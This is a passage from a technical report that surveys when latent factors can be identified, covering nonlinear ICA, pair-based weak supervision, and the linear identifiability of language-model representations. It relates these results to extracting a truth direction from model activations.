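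The theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner gives the same count of 2n + 1 without assuming an exponential family. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the factors in a rival explanation. In that explanation, too, the log-density difference is a sum of functions of one factor each, so its mixed derivative with respect to two different factors yⱼ and yₖ is zero. Writing the same derivative in terms of the true factors gives, for every u,

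Σᵢ [qᵢ″(zᵢ, u) · (∂zᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂yₖ) + qᵢ′(zᵢ, u) · ∂²zᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = c(y)

where qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ are the slope and curvature of factor i's log density. The derivatives of zᵢ and the term c(y) do not depend on u. Subtracting the baseline equation removes c(y) and leaves 2n unknowns, one product of first derivatives and one mixed second derivative for each factor. If 2n further environments change the slopes and curvatures in linearly independent ways, every unknown must be zero. Each true factor then depends on only one of the rival factors, because otherwise some product of first derivatives would not be zero.

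Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner remark that Gaussian factors with changing mean and variance are too simple for this theorem. That seems to be a slip, because such factors meet the stated condition that no two sufficient statistics have proportional pairs of first and second derivatives. The pairs are (1, 0) for z and (2z, 2) for z².

Identifying 1,000 factors takes 2,001 environments. A researcher who used the source of each statement as the auxiliary variable would need 2,001 sources, each with enough statements to reveal its distribution. The number depends on all the factors that affect the data, including those the researcher doesn't care about. If only the variances change, each factor has one changing statistic, and the number of environments falls to 1,001, one more than the number of factors.

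These counts are sufficient for the proofs, but none of the theorems shows they are necessary. In the first example, two environments were enough for two factors because the rival explanations were limited to rotations. A researcher who can restrict the mixing function may therefore need far fewer environments than the general theorems require.

### Turning the theorem into a training method

Estimating the density of high-dimensional data is difficult. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner avoid it by training a classifier, in three steps:

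1. Pair each observation x with its own value of u. These are the real pairs.
2. Shuffle the values of u among the observations to make false pairs.
3. Train a neural network to distinguish real pairs from false ones, using a score of the form r(x, u) = ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + ⋯ + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u).

The sigmoid of the score is the probability that a pair is real. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible score is log p(x | u) − log p(x), where the Jacobian again cancels. The form of the score lets each feature hᵢ interact with u only separately from the other features. If the assumptions hold and the network keeps h invertible, the features must match the latent factors, up to reordering and a separate function applied to each factor.

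Suppose environments A and B from the first example are equally common and an observation has z₁ = 2. The ideal classifier gives it a 58% chance of being a real pair if its label is B and a 38% chance if its label is A. The corresponding scores, in log-odds, are 0.324 and −0.483. Their difference of 0.807 is the log of 2.24, the ratio of the observation's density in B to its density in A, so the classifier estimates this ratio without estimating either density.

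Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner tested the method on 65,536 data points, which they generated by mixing five artificial factors with a random neural network. The method was about as accurate as time-contrastive learning. The theorem requires h to be invertible, but they did not enforce this and hope that it matters only for the proof. In some runs they also applied linear ICA to the features, although the theorem implies that this should be unnecessary.

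iVAE does not need false pairs. It fits a model of how u determines the distribution of the factors and how the factors produce x, by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the data. As *I Don't Need u* (2021) summarises, the guarantee requires an infinitely flexible model, unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the global maximum. The family of distributions that the method uses to infer the factors must also contain the correct one. A trained iVAE meets these conditions only approximately, so a good fit does not by itself show that it has found the factors.

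### When the environments barely differ

The variability assumption either holds or fails, but with limited data it matters how nearly it fails. Suppose the first factor's variance rises from 1 to 1.1 instead of 4. The 45-degree rotation then gives a covariance of 0.05 in environment B and a correlation of about 0.048. The table shows roughly how many observations from B would make the correlation twice its standard error, by a calculation made for this report:

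| Variance of z₁ in environment B | Correlation after rotation | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1.1 | 0.048 | 1,800 |
| 1.01 | 0.005 | 160,000 |

When the change in variance is small, halving it quadruples the number of observations needed to distinguish the true factors from the rotated ones. With fewer observations, the rotated factors fit almost as well, so a low training loss doesn't show that the model has found the true factors. The nearly equal eigenvalues in the analysis of CCS caused the same problem.

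With many factors, a large overall change between environments does not guarantee that every factor can be identified. If two Gaussian factors have mean zero and their variances always change in proportion, their joint distribution stays round after rescaling, so the analyst cannot separate them, however much the other factors vary. If one of the two were the truth variable, the analyst could not isolate it.

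Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derived an error bound for the classifier method with N examples. They measure how close the variability condition is to failing by the smallest singular value, σ, of the matrix of changes in slope and curvature. This number is zero when the condition fails. For a fixed network, their bound has the form

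error ≤ constant × (1/σ²) × (a/√N + ν)^(1/2)

where a is a constant and ν measures how far the best available network falls short of the ideal classifier. More data does not reduce ν. If ν is negligible, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples. Halving σ quadruples the bound, which takes 256 times as many examples to offset.

These are upper limits on the error, so the actual requirements may be much lower. In the example above, halving the change in variance only quadrupled the data needed, although the rival explanations there were limited to rotations. The bound also assumes that the learned features are invertible and that training finds the best possible classifier.

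The error in this bound is the squared size of the mixed second derivatives that connect the learned features to the true factors. Lyu and Fu claim that the factors are separated when these derivatives are all zero, but a rotation is linear, so its second derivatives are also all zero even though it mixes the factors. Their proof sketch appears repairable, because the same linear equations also contain the products of first derivatives, which can be used to detect a rotation.

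Lyu and Fu ran experiments with two factors and five time frames, matching the theorem's 2n + 1. Recovery improved as they widened the network from 4 to 64 units per layer, then worsened as they widened it further. This fits the predicted trade-off between a network too small to represent the ideal classifier and one too large for the data. They did not vary σ, so the experiments do not test how errors grow as the variability condition comes close to failing.

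### The 2026 sample-size formula

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* claims a much more convenient result. It states that the number of examples needed is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)

where d is the number of factors, δ is the allowed probability of failure and ε is one minus the average correlation between true and recovered factors. Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between any two environments. The formula would let researchers plan how much data to collect, and the paper claims that no method could do better than this rate. The proofs do not support these claims.

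The main problem is that a positive Δ does not imply variability. If two environments have different means but all factors have variance 1 in both, Δ is positive. The paper's proof that the formula is optimal uses environments of this kind. But with three or more factors, rotating them around the line through the two means leaves both distributions unchanged, so no amount of data can reveal the right factors, even though the formula gives a finite number.

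The rate has a separate problem. According to the proof, the excess loss (the loss above the best possible value) shrinks in proportion to d/n for n examples. But the inequality used to derive this rate still contains a term proportional to √(d/n), which is larger when n is large. If that slower rate is the true one, then by the paper's own reasoning the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 would then take 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

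The proof also includes no derivation of the claim that Δ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss at the solution. The argument for optimality depends on detecting the signs of the factors, but the paper's error measure is unaffected by them.

The experiments add to these doubts. The formula predicts that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples should reduce it by about 78%. In the best of 15 training set-ups, the fitted trend implies a reduction of only 0.4%. In one experiment, 5,000 examples are reported to be enough for an error of 0.10 with ten factors. In another, with the same number of examples and factors and the same Δ, the reported errors are between 0.53 and 0.65.

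*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* attributes the flat trend to imperfect optimisation. As evidence, it reports that when training started near the correct solution, the error fell from 0.576 to 0.513 with more data. That suggests training is difficult, but 0.513 is still a large error for a network that started near the correct solution and trained on 10,000 examples.

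## How do pairs of examples restore identifiability?

An auxiliary variable helps when the distribution of the factors changes from one environment to the next. Within a single environment, a researcher can compare examples instead. Two photographs taken a moment apart usually show the same object in the same light, even if nobody has labeled either one. Researchers use the term weak supervision for information about how examples relate that doesn't include labels for the factors.

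Pairs help because the rival explanations in the impossibility theorem reproduce the distribution of single images but not necessarily the distribution of pairs. In the earlier example, moving the disc without changing its brightness changed both rotated factors. An analyst who knows that only one factor differs between the images before and after the move can therefore reject the rotated factors.

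### Labels, matches and ranks

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses three kinds of supervision for a chosen factor, such as the size of an object. In the paper, "weak supervision" includes labels for some of the factors.

- **Restricted labelling:** the researcher knows the object's size in every image, but not the other factors.
- **Match-pairing:** the researcher has pairs of images in which the objects have the same size, without knowing what that size is. The other factors can differ.
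- **Rank-pairing:** the researcher has pairs of unrelated images and knows which object in each pair is larger.

Shu and colleagues also split disentanglement into two properties. Suppose a model generates images from several coordinates, one of which, Z₁, is meant to represent size. Z₁ is consistent with size if fixing Z₁ keeps the size fixed, even when the other coordinates change. Z₁ is restricted to size if changing Z₁ alone changes only the size. Z₁ disentangles size if it has both properties.

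All three kinds of supervision guarantee consistency, provided the model exactly reproduces the distribution of the supervised data. In the proof for match-pairing, the model makes pairs by keeping Z₁ and redrawing the other coordinates. The two objects in a real pair always have the same size, so if the model's pairs have the same distribution, the two objects in each of its pairs must also have the same size. Redrawing the other coordinates therefore never changes the size.

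None of the three guarantees restrictiveness. In Shu and colleagues' counterexample, one factor is an angle and two others give a point in a disc, which we can picture as an object's hue on a colour wheel and its position on a round plate. Even if the researcher knows the hue in every image, a model could use Z₁ to represent the hue correctly and also to rotate the plate by that angle. If Z₁ is 0 degrees and the other coordinates are (1, 0), the object appears at (1, 0). Changing Z₁ to 90 degrees changes the object's hue but also moves it to (0, 1). Since the objects are spread evenly over the plate, rotating it doesn't affect their distribution, and the model still fits the images and labels perfectly.

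Pairs that differ only in size match on every other factor, so they guarantee that the coordinates other than Z₁, taken together, are consistent with those factors. Changing Z₁ alone then can't affect those factors.

| Supervision for size | Consistent | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Size labels | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Pairs that match on size | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Pairs ranked by size | Yes | Not guaranteed |
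| Pairs that differ only in size | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Pairs that match on size and pairs that differ only in size | Yes | Yes |

Guarantees for groups of factors also combine. If one pair of coordinates is consistent with size and shape, and another with shape and colour, the coordinate the pairs share is consistent with shape. If every factor has its own consistent coordinate, the whole representation is disentangled.

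A truth probe only reads the activations, so it needs only consistency, meaning that its output depends on truth and nothing else. This application to truth probes is our own. Changing what a model treats as true by editing one coordinate would also require restrictiveness. The guarantees allow discrete factors, so they could cover a truth variable with only two values. They also establish which coordinate represents truth, because the researcher chose the factor to match on. But to match statements on truth, the researcher must already know that they have the same truth value.

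Shu and colleagues tested their predictions by training 864 image generators on pictures of coloured shapes, each with supervision for one factor or a small group of factors. The supervised factors generally scored highest on the property that their supervision guarantees. Consistency and restrictiveness were also strongly correlated across the models, although neither implies the other. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the models' inductive bias, which they suspect led earlier researchers to believe that labels or matched pairs for a factor were enough to disentangle it.

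Measuring consistency doesn't require knowing the factors' values. The score compares how much a coordinate differs between matched images with how much it differs between random ones. If the average squared difference is 0.1 for images that match on size and 2.0 for random images, the score is 1 − 0.1/2.0 = 0.95.

### Pairs that share unknown factors

Match-pairing requires the researcher to know which factors the two images share. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that knowing how many factors changed can be enough. In its setting, the first image has randomly drawn factors z. The second image keeps the values of a random set S of these factors and gets new values for the other k. The researcher sees only the two images.

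The theorem has four conditions:

1. The factors are independent and vary continuously.
2. The mixing function is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is also smooth.
3. The number of changed factors, k, is the same for every pair, and the researcher knows it.
4. For every factor i, two independent draws of the shared set, S and S′, have a positive probability of overlapping in exactly that factor: P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0.

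Any model that satisfies these conditions and reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the factors, though it may reorder them and transform each one by its own invertible function.

Suppose the factors are a disc's position, brightness and size, and exactly one of them changes in each pair, with each equally likely to change. The shared set is then {position, brightness}, {position, size} or {brightness, size}. The probability that two draws overlap only in position is 2/9, because one must be {position, brightness} and the other {position, size}. The same is true of brightness and size, so the fourth condition holds and all three factors are identifiable.

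The proof works because a coordinate that stays the same within a pair can't depend on a factor that changed. Within pairs that share position and brightness, two coordinates stay the same, so those two depend only on position and brightness. Within pairs that share position and size, two coordinates stay the same, so those two depend only on position and size. The coordinate in both sets can depend only on position. The researcher doesn't need to be told which pairs share the same factors, because a different set of coordinates stays the same for each set of shared factors.

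Now suppose position and brightness change in every pair and size never does. The shared set is always {size}, so no two draws of it overlap in only position or only brightness. Size is still identifiable, but position and brightness can't be separated. For example, if position and brightness change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.7), the rotated factors change from (0.50, 0.50) to about (0.70, 0.90). Two factors change under either description, and both descriptions give every pair the same probability. Adding pairs in which only size changes would not help, because position and brightness would still either both change or both stay the same.

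| What changes in a pair | Possible shared sets | What the pairs identify |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | {position, brightness}, {position, size}, {brightness, size} | Each factor |
| Position and brightness | {size} | Size, and the other two as a block |

The published proof also includes the claim that, for a fixed shared set, the changed coordinates depend only on the changed factors. By our own check, this is false when two or more factors change. If two of the changed factors are Gaussian, a rival explanation can rotate them by an angle that depends on a shared factor, much as the plate rotated with the hue. The theorem still holds because the argument above uses only the coordinates that stay the same.

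The fourth condition is also stronger than necessary, again by our own argument. Suppose position never changes, and each pair differs either only in brightness or only in size. Then no two shared sets overlap in brightness alone. The overlap of the two sets still isolates position, and the coordinate that stays the same only when size changes can depend only on position and brightness. It must also be independent of position, so it must be a fixed function of brightness alone. The same reasoning isolates size. A factor can therefore be identifiable even if it never changes, as long as the others do.

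### Experiments on image pairs

Locatello and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by training over 15,000 models on five image data sets, one of which contained photographs of a robot arm. About 9,000 were unsupervised models for comparison, and 6,000 learned from pairs. They made each pair by choosing the factors for one image, then resampling some of them to produce the second.

Since the number of changed factors is usually unknown in practice, their method estimates it separately for each pair. The encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into coordinates, gives a probability distribution for each coordinate. The method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence δᵢ between the two images' distributions for coordinate i, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest values:

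τ = ½(maxᵢ δᵢ + minᵢ δᵢ)

The method treats coordinates whose divergence is below the threshold as shared, and replaces the two images' distributions for each of them with an average. For example, if four coordinates have divergences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 6.1, the threshold is 3.1, halfway between the smallest and the largest, and only the last coordinate counts as changed. If the third divergence were 2.0, the method would still treat that coordinate as shared, even if a factor behind it had changed slightly. The method also assumes that at least one factor stayed the same.

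Models trained on pairs consistently scored higher for disentanglement than unsupervised models. They remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to select the best unsupervised models. They performed better when fewer factors changed between the two examples. Knowing which factor had changed generally helped when only one had. When others had changed too, this knowledge could hurt an older method, which assumed that no other factor had changed.

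The models trained on pairs could also be compared without labels. Locatello and colleagues selected models by how accurately each one reconstructed both images after averaging the shared coordinates. In the 2019 study of unsupervised models, no quantity computed without labels had consistently tracked disentanglement. Averaging probably makes reconstruction accuracy a better guide to disentanglement, because a model that averages a coordinate affected by the change between the images loses information it needs to reconstruct them.

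These results show that pairs can work when researchers control how the pairs are made. The data sets had discrete factors, which the theorem does not cover. The team also knew that every pair had the required structure, which is not assured for naturally occurring pairs.

A small number of labels also helped in image studies. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues studied over 52,000 models in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019). They found that 100 labelled examples, at most 0.5% of each data set, were enough to select well-disentangled models, even when the labels were somewhat inaccurate.

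### Separating what stays from what changes

The 2020 theorem assumes independent factors, which would exclude many real data sets. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption and proved a weaker result. They studied pairs made by editing an image, for example by cropping it or distorting its colours. They use "content" for the factors that never change within a pair and "style" for those that may. Style may depend on content, and the factors within each group may depend on each other.

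Under their assumptions, pairs identify the content as a block. The learned representation ĉ contains all the information about the true content c and nothing else:

ĉ = h(c), where h is some invertible function

Since h can be any invertible function, it may mix the content factors. If position and brightness are the content and size is the style, the theorem guarantees two numbers that together determine position and brightness, but each number may depend on both.

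The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, and the factors must have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere. Each style factor must have some chance of changing, though not necessarily on its own, and the researcher must know how many content factors there are. One version of the theorem uses an encoder g whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, trained to minimise

loss = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

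where x and x̃ are the two images and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. The first term is zero only if both images have the same representation, which excludes style. A constant output would also satisfy it, but the entropy term favours outputs that fill the available space evenly, so the encoder has to keep all the content. In our comparison, the two terms play roles similar to consistency and confidence in CCS.

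Von Kügelgen and colleagues use Darmois's construction to turn the content into independent, uniform components, which shows that the loss can reach its minimum. Different solutions of the construction all reach this minimum, so the factors inside the block stay mixed.

In a simulation with five content and five style factors, the learned representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content. It explained only about 7% of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. The higher figure does not by itself show that the method failed, because content helps to predict style when style depends on it.

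The results on rendered images fit the theory less well. An object's class should be content under any of the edits, since cropping or recolouring a picture doesn't change what kind of object it shows. Yet the score for recovering the class was only 0.42 with colour distortion alone, compared with at least 0.97 when the team combined it with crops. When they changed the underlying factors directly instead of editing the finished image, the score was 1.00. They suggest that editing images introduces variation the theory doesn't cover, and that the encoder can use other features shared by the two images as shortcuts.

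Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that the choice of edits determines what counts as content. If no edit changes the background, the background is content too, and the theorem gives no way to separate it from the object's class.

### Factors that change together

Overlapping comparisons can split a block. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, consider several simultaneous views of one situation, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test of the same patient. Each view depends on only some of the factors. They proved that the factors common to any group of views are identifiable as a block, without assuming that the factors are independent. In their main example, four views depend on these factors:

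| View | Factors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 identify the block of factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, and adding view 3 narrows it to factors 1, 2 and 3. All four views together narrow it to factors 1 and 2. No combination of views can separate those two, because every view that depends on one also depends on the other.

*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion using the factors that change instead of the factors that are shared. Each example comes with several altered versions, made by adding unknown shifts to its factors. The shifts are the same for every example. If each shift changes one factor, and together the shifts cover all the factors, the factors are identifiable up to order, scale and an added constant. If the shifts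 change separate blocks of factors, only the blocks are identifiable, but if the blocks overlap, the overlaps are identifiable too. For example, if some shifts change position and brightness, and others change brightness and size, brightness can be isolated.

Ahuja and colleagues allow any continuous distribution of the factors, so they don't need independence, but they do rely on a technical condition that excludes certain wavy functions. Suppose every shift adds exactly 1 to one of two factors. The rival factors

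ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.1 sin(2πz₂) and ẑ₂ = z₂

would also change one at a time and by exactly 1, because adding 1 to z₂ leaves the sine unchanged. Only the technical condition rules them out, although data with shifts of other sizes could do so as well. This example is our own.

The theorems rely on different assumptions, but in all of them, pairs can separate two factors only if one factor changes without the other in some pairs. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since each theorem also needs its own conditions on the mixing function and the data. If two factors always change together, as a text's truth and its final word do in yes/no contrast pairs, the comparisons alone cannot separate them, however many pairs there are.

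## What can be recovered if language models encode concepts linearly?

The impossibility theorem depends on an unrestricted mixing function. The linear representation hypothesis restricts it severely, because it treats a model's activations as a weighted sum of concept directions:

h = Gc

The vector c lists the strengths of d concepts in a text, and each column of the matrix G is the direction of one concept in a space of p dimensions. If the encoding is linear, we can exclude rival explanations that need a curved mixing function, but many linear ones remain. The activations come from one training run, so we first need to know how much they could differ in another run.

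### Models that predict the same text

The last step of a language model is simple enough to analyse exactly. The model turns a text x into a final representation f(x) with M numbers, and holds a vector v(y) of the same length for every token y. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·v(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·v(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form give every text the same next-token probabilities, then their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form.

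The proof compares two tokens at a time. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x) = (v(y₁) − v(y₂))·f(x)

The left side must be the same for both models, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation relating the two models' representations of a text. If M pairs have linearly independent difference vectors in both models, we can solve the equations and get f(x) = A f̃(x), where the tilde marks the second model and the matrix A is the same for every text. Roeder and colleagues call this linear independence requirement the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least M + 1 tokens, so a model with 4,096 dimensions needs at least 4,097, far fewer than most vocabularies contain.

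For example, suppose M = 2 and the tokens are "yes", "no" and "perhaps". In the first model, the vectors for "yes" and "perhaps" differ from the vector for "no" by (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, they differ by (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the first model represents a text as (1, 2), the log ratios are 1 and 2, so the second model must represent it as (−1, 2). For every text, the second model's first number is the first model's first number minus its second.

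The theorem requires two models to assign identical probabilities, and separately trained models never quite do. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to matching linearly with more data, larger networks and longer training. But Nielsen and colleagues later showed that two models can be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind the usual training loss, and still have different final representations.

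### Linear properties that hold in all models or none

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have the same number of dimensions. Without these assumptions, the linear map connects only the parts of the two representations that affect next-token probabilities. Suppose f(x) has three numbers, but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third number then has no effect on predictions, so an equivalent model could replace it with any function of the text. If truth affected only that number, a model with a perfect truth direction could be equivalent to a model without one.

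In the part of the representation that affects predictions, some linear properties hold either in all equivalent models or in none. One is whether a linear probe on f(x) can predict the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if a particular question followed the text. Marconato and colleagues use the question "Is the text written in English?" If such a probe exists for one model and uses only this part of the representation, every equivalent model has such a probe too.

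If we replace the question with "Is this statement true?", we get a kind of truth probe, though this application is our own. The probe would predict the model's answer, which can differ from what the model treats as true. If a model has learned to repeat a common misconception, the probe would label it true.

Other properties are less stable. In many models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". In an equivalent model, the two differences may be parallel only in the part of the space that affects predictions.

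Marconato and colleagues also point out that a real model may be too small to match the distribution of its training text. The formula above never gives a token a probability of zero, but some sequences never occur in real text. Two well-trained models may therefore both get the distribution wrong, and the theorem does not guarantee that they get it wrong in the same way.

### Middle layers

Truth probes usually work best in the middle layers, which these theorems do not cover. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend the analysis to them. Suppose two runs produce the same outputs, and the layers after the chosen one stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The two runs' activations at the chosen layer then match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

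ε = constant × √(2L + L²)

If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L and the error are both zero. But the square root makes the bound fall slowly as L decreases. The square-root term multiplies the constant by 0.46 when L is 0.1 and by 0.14 when L is 0.01. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to measure in practice.

They then use linear ICA to remove most of the remaining freedom. If one run's activations are a rotated copy of another's, the least Gaussian directions rotate along with them, so ICA finds matching components in both runs, up to order and sign. This works even if no independent factors generated the data, as long as one set of directions is clearly less Gaussian than any other.

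To test this, Nelson and colleagues aligned pairs of separately trained models. They measured the remaining distance between matching representations as a share of the diameter of the representation space:

| Allowed transformation | Two Pythia-160M language models | Two masked autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering only | 0.219 | 0.197 |
| ICA on each model | 0.202 | 0.145 |
| Best rigid map | 0.150 | 0.109 |
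| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.036 |

ICA closed 59% of the gap between reordering and the best rigid map for the masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of their input, but only 25% for the language models. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear match between language models as excellent, but its error was more than three times the error for the autoencoders.

### Agreement between models and recovery of the world

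Nelson and colleagues call a representation statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same one, up to a stated class of changes. They call it structurally identifiable if every such run also recovers a particular hidden part of the process that generated the data. Statistical identifiability doesn't guarantee structural identifiability, because the runs can all produce the same representation without recovering that hidden part.

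Structural identifiability requires assumptions about the world as well as the model. Nelson and colleagues prove structural identifiability for autoencoders that reconstruct their input perfectly, provided the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian and the true mixing function nearly preserves distances. They also tested plain autoencoders on four image data sets, using a score that measures how far each coordinate encodes only one factor. Adding ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method, though they used labels to choose the training settings. The theorem does not apply to a language model that predicts the next token, because such a model does not reconstruct its input.

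Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, attempt a structural result for language models. They assume that hidden discrete concepts c generate both the text x and the next token, and derive

f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + k

where A is an invertible matrix and k is a constant vector. The representation would then be a linear mixture of the log probabilities of the concepts given the text. Liu and colleagues argue that the approximation improves as the text comes closer to determining the concepts.

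Our own calculation suggests the opposite in an ordinary case. Suppose a yes-or-no concept is present in half of all texts, and one of two words comes next. The first word has a probability of 0.7 if the concept is present and 0.3 if absent. When the text makes the concept 99% certain, the log ratio of the two words is 0.83, but the approximation gives 1.84. At 99.99% certainty, the log ratio is 0.85 and the approximation gives 3.68. The approximation is exact if the next word also reveals the concept with certainty, but few words do.

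### A linear map can move any direction

Suppose the linear theorems held exactly. For any two directions u and v, some invertible matrix A sends u to v. If one model stores truth along u, an equivalent model can store truth along v, where the first model might have stored sentiment. Every linear probe survives the change, because new weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give the same score on the new activations:

((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h

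The probe for truth survives, but so does the probe for sentiment, and the theorem treats them alike.

The linear map can also change which direction has the most variance. Suppose truth shifts the first coordinate of f(x) by ±2 and sentiment shifts the second by ±1, so that the top principal component is truth. An equivalent model can multiply the second coordinate by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every token vector by 10. Its next-token probabilities are the same for every text, but its top principal component is sentiment. This argument is our own, and it implies that PCA can find truth in one model and miss it in another that produces the same text. A rotation would not have this effect, so PCA is less vulnerable to this problem in middle layers, to the extent that the rigid match there holds.

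### Independence and sparse connections

To separate concepts, we need an assumption that holds for the right axes and fails for the others. Linear ICA assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) rederive linear ICA's guarantee by finding the transformations that keep both the concepts and the mixing function within the assumptions. Only these transformations can produce a rival explanation of the data, and for linear ICA they only reorder the concepts or change their signs.

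This guarantee requires at least as many dimensions as concepts. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could come from the first two concepts together or from the third alone, so even an analyst who knew all three directions could not always tell which concepts were present.

Correlated concepts cause a different problem. If half of a set of statements are true, half are widely believed, and truth and belief agree on 80% of them, then truth and belief have a correlation of 0.6. ICA returns uncorrelated components, so it cannot return both truth and belief. It may return neither, because it looks for components that are as non-Gaussian as possible. One common measure of non-Gaussianity, the sum of the components' squared excess kurtoses, is 7.1 for the sum and difference of truth and belief, but only 4.1 for truth and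 an uncorrelated partner.

A second assumption is that each factor affects only a few of the observed variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* requires that for every factor, some set of observed variables has only that factor in common. The analyst then looks for the mixing function with the fewest connections. Under further conditions, this identifies the factors even when the mixing is nonlinear, and it can separate Gaussian factors, which ordinary linear ICA cannot do. Suppose one factor affects variables 1, 2 and 5, and another affects variables 3, 4 and 5, which makes six connections. Any rotation of the factors that does more than reorder them or change their signs connects both factors to each of the first four variables, which makes at least nine.

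The further conditions matter because, without them, two equally sparse explanations can fit the same data. For example, suppose three Gaussian factors produce x₁ = z₁ + 2z₂, x₂ = z₂ + 2z₃ and x₃ = z₃ + 2z₁. Each pair of x variables shares one factor, as the theory requires, but swapping the coefficients 1 and 2 throughout leaves every variance at 5 and every covariance at 2.

The assumption that connections are sparse is also doubtful for activations. Squires and Ravikumar note that a single coordinate typically combines many concepts, and an invertible linear map can turn a sparse matrix of connections into a dense one. The guarantees also require independent factors and no more factors than observed variables.

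### Sparse autoencoders

Another kind of sparsity is in the texts rather than the connections. A language model may represent thousands of concepts, but a given sentence involves only a few. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts each activation vector into a list of concept strengths, usually much longer than the vector and mostly zeros. It then reconstructs the vector by adding up learned directions, each weighted by its concept's strength.

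In the example with three concepts and two dimensions, suppose that only one concept is active at a time. Then the activation (1, 1) must come from the third concept, and all the data lie on three lines through the origin. An analyst can find these lines without assuming that the concepts are independent.

Squires and Ravikumar state the general condition in terms of the spark of G, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If at most s concepts are active in any text, and

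spark(G) > 2s

then the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. One part of the proof is short. Suppose two lists c and c′, each with at most s active concepts, gave the same activations. Their difference would have at most 2s non-zero entries, and G would send it to zero. That would make 2s or fewer columns linearly dependent, which the condition forbids.

The theorem allows concepts to be correlated, but it assumes that every combination of up to s concepts has some chance of occurring and that their strengths vary continuously. If two concepts were only active together, with varying strengths, their activations would fill a plane, and other pairs of directions in that plane would fit them equally well.

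How the model encodes truth therefore matters, though applying the theorem to truth is again our own step. If truth shifts the activations one way for true statements and the opposite way for false ones, it is active in every statement, so combinations without it never occur. If "true" and "false" have separate directions, the two are never active together. The theorem covers neither case. A single direction that is active only for true statements would fit it better.

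| Assumption | More concepts than dimensions | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts (linear ICA) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sparse connections | Not covered | Not covered |
| Few active concepts, with spark(G) > 2s | Covered | Covered if every small combination can occur |

Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the spark condition, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them. Squires and Ravikumar note that different random seeds can produce very different concepts from the same data. They suggest checking the spark after training. If the condition holds, the result is identifiable among models that satisfy it. Computing the spark exactly is intractable for large matrices, but some lower bounds are quicker to compute, such as 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two concept directions.

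That bound is limited when concepts greatly outnumber dimensions. If 65,536 directions share 4,096 dimensions, some pair must have a similarity of at least 0.015, however well the directions are spread out. The quick check can therefore certify at most 33 active concepts per text. The true spark may be higher than the bound, but the researcher would need another method to show it.

### The naming gap

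Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly and returned 65,536 separate components, one of which was the truth variable. The researcher would still have to find that component and work out which end of it meant "true". We call this missing step the naming gap.

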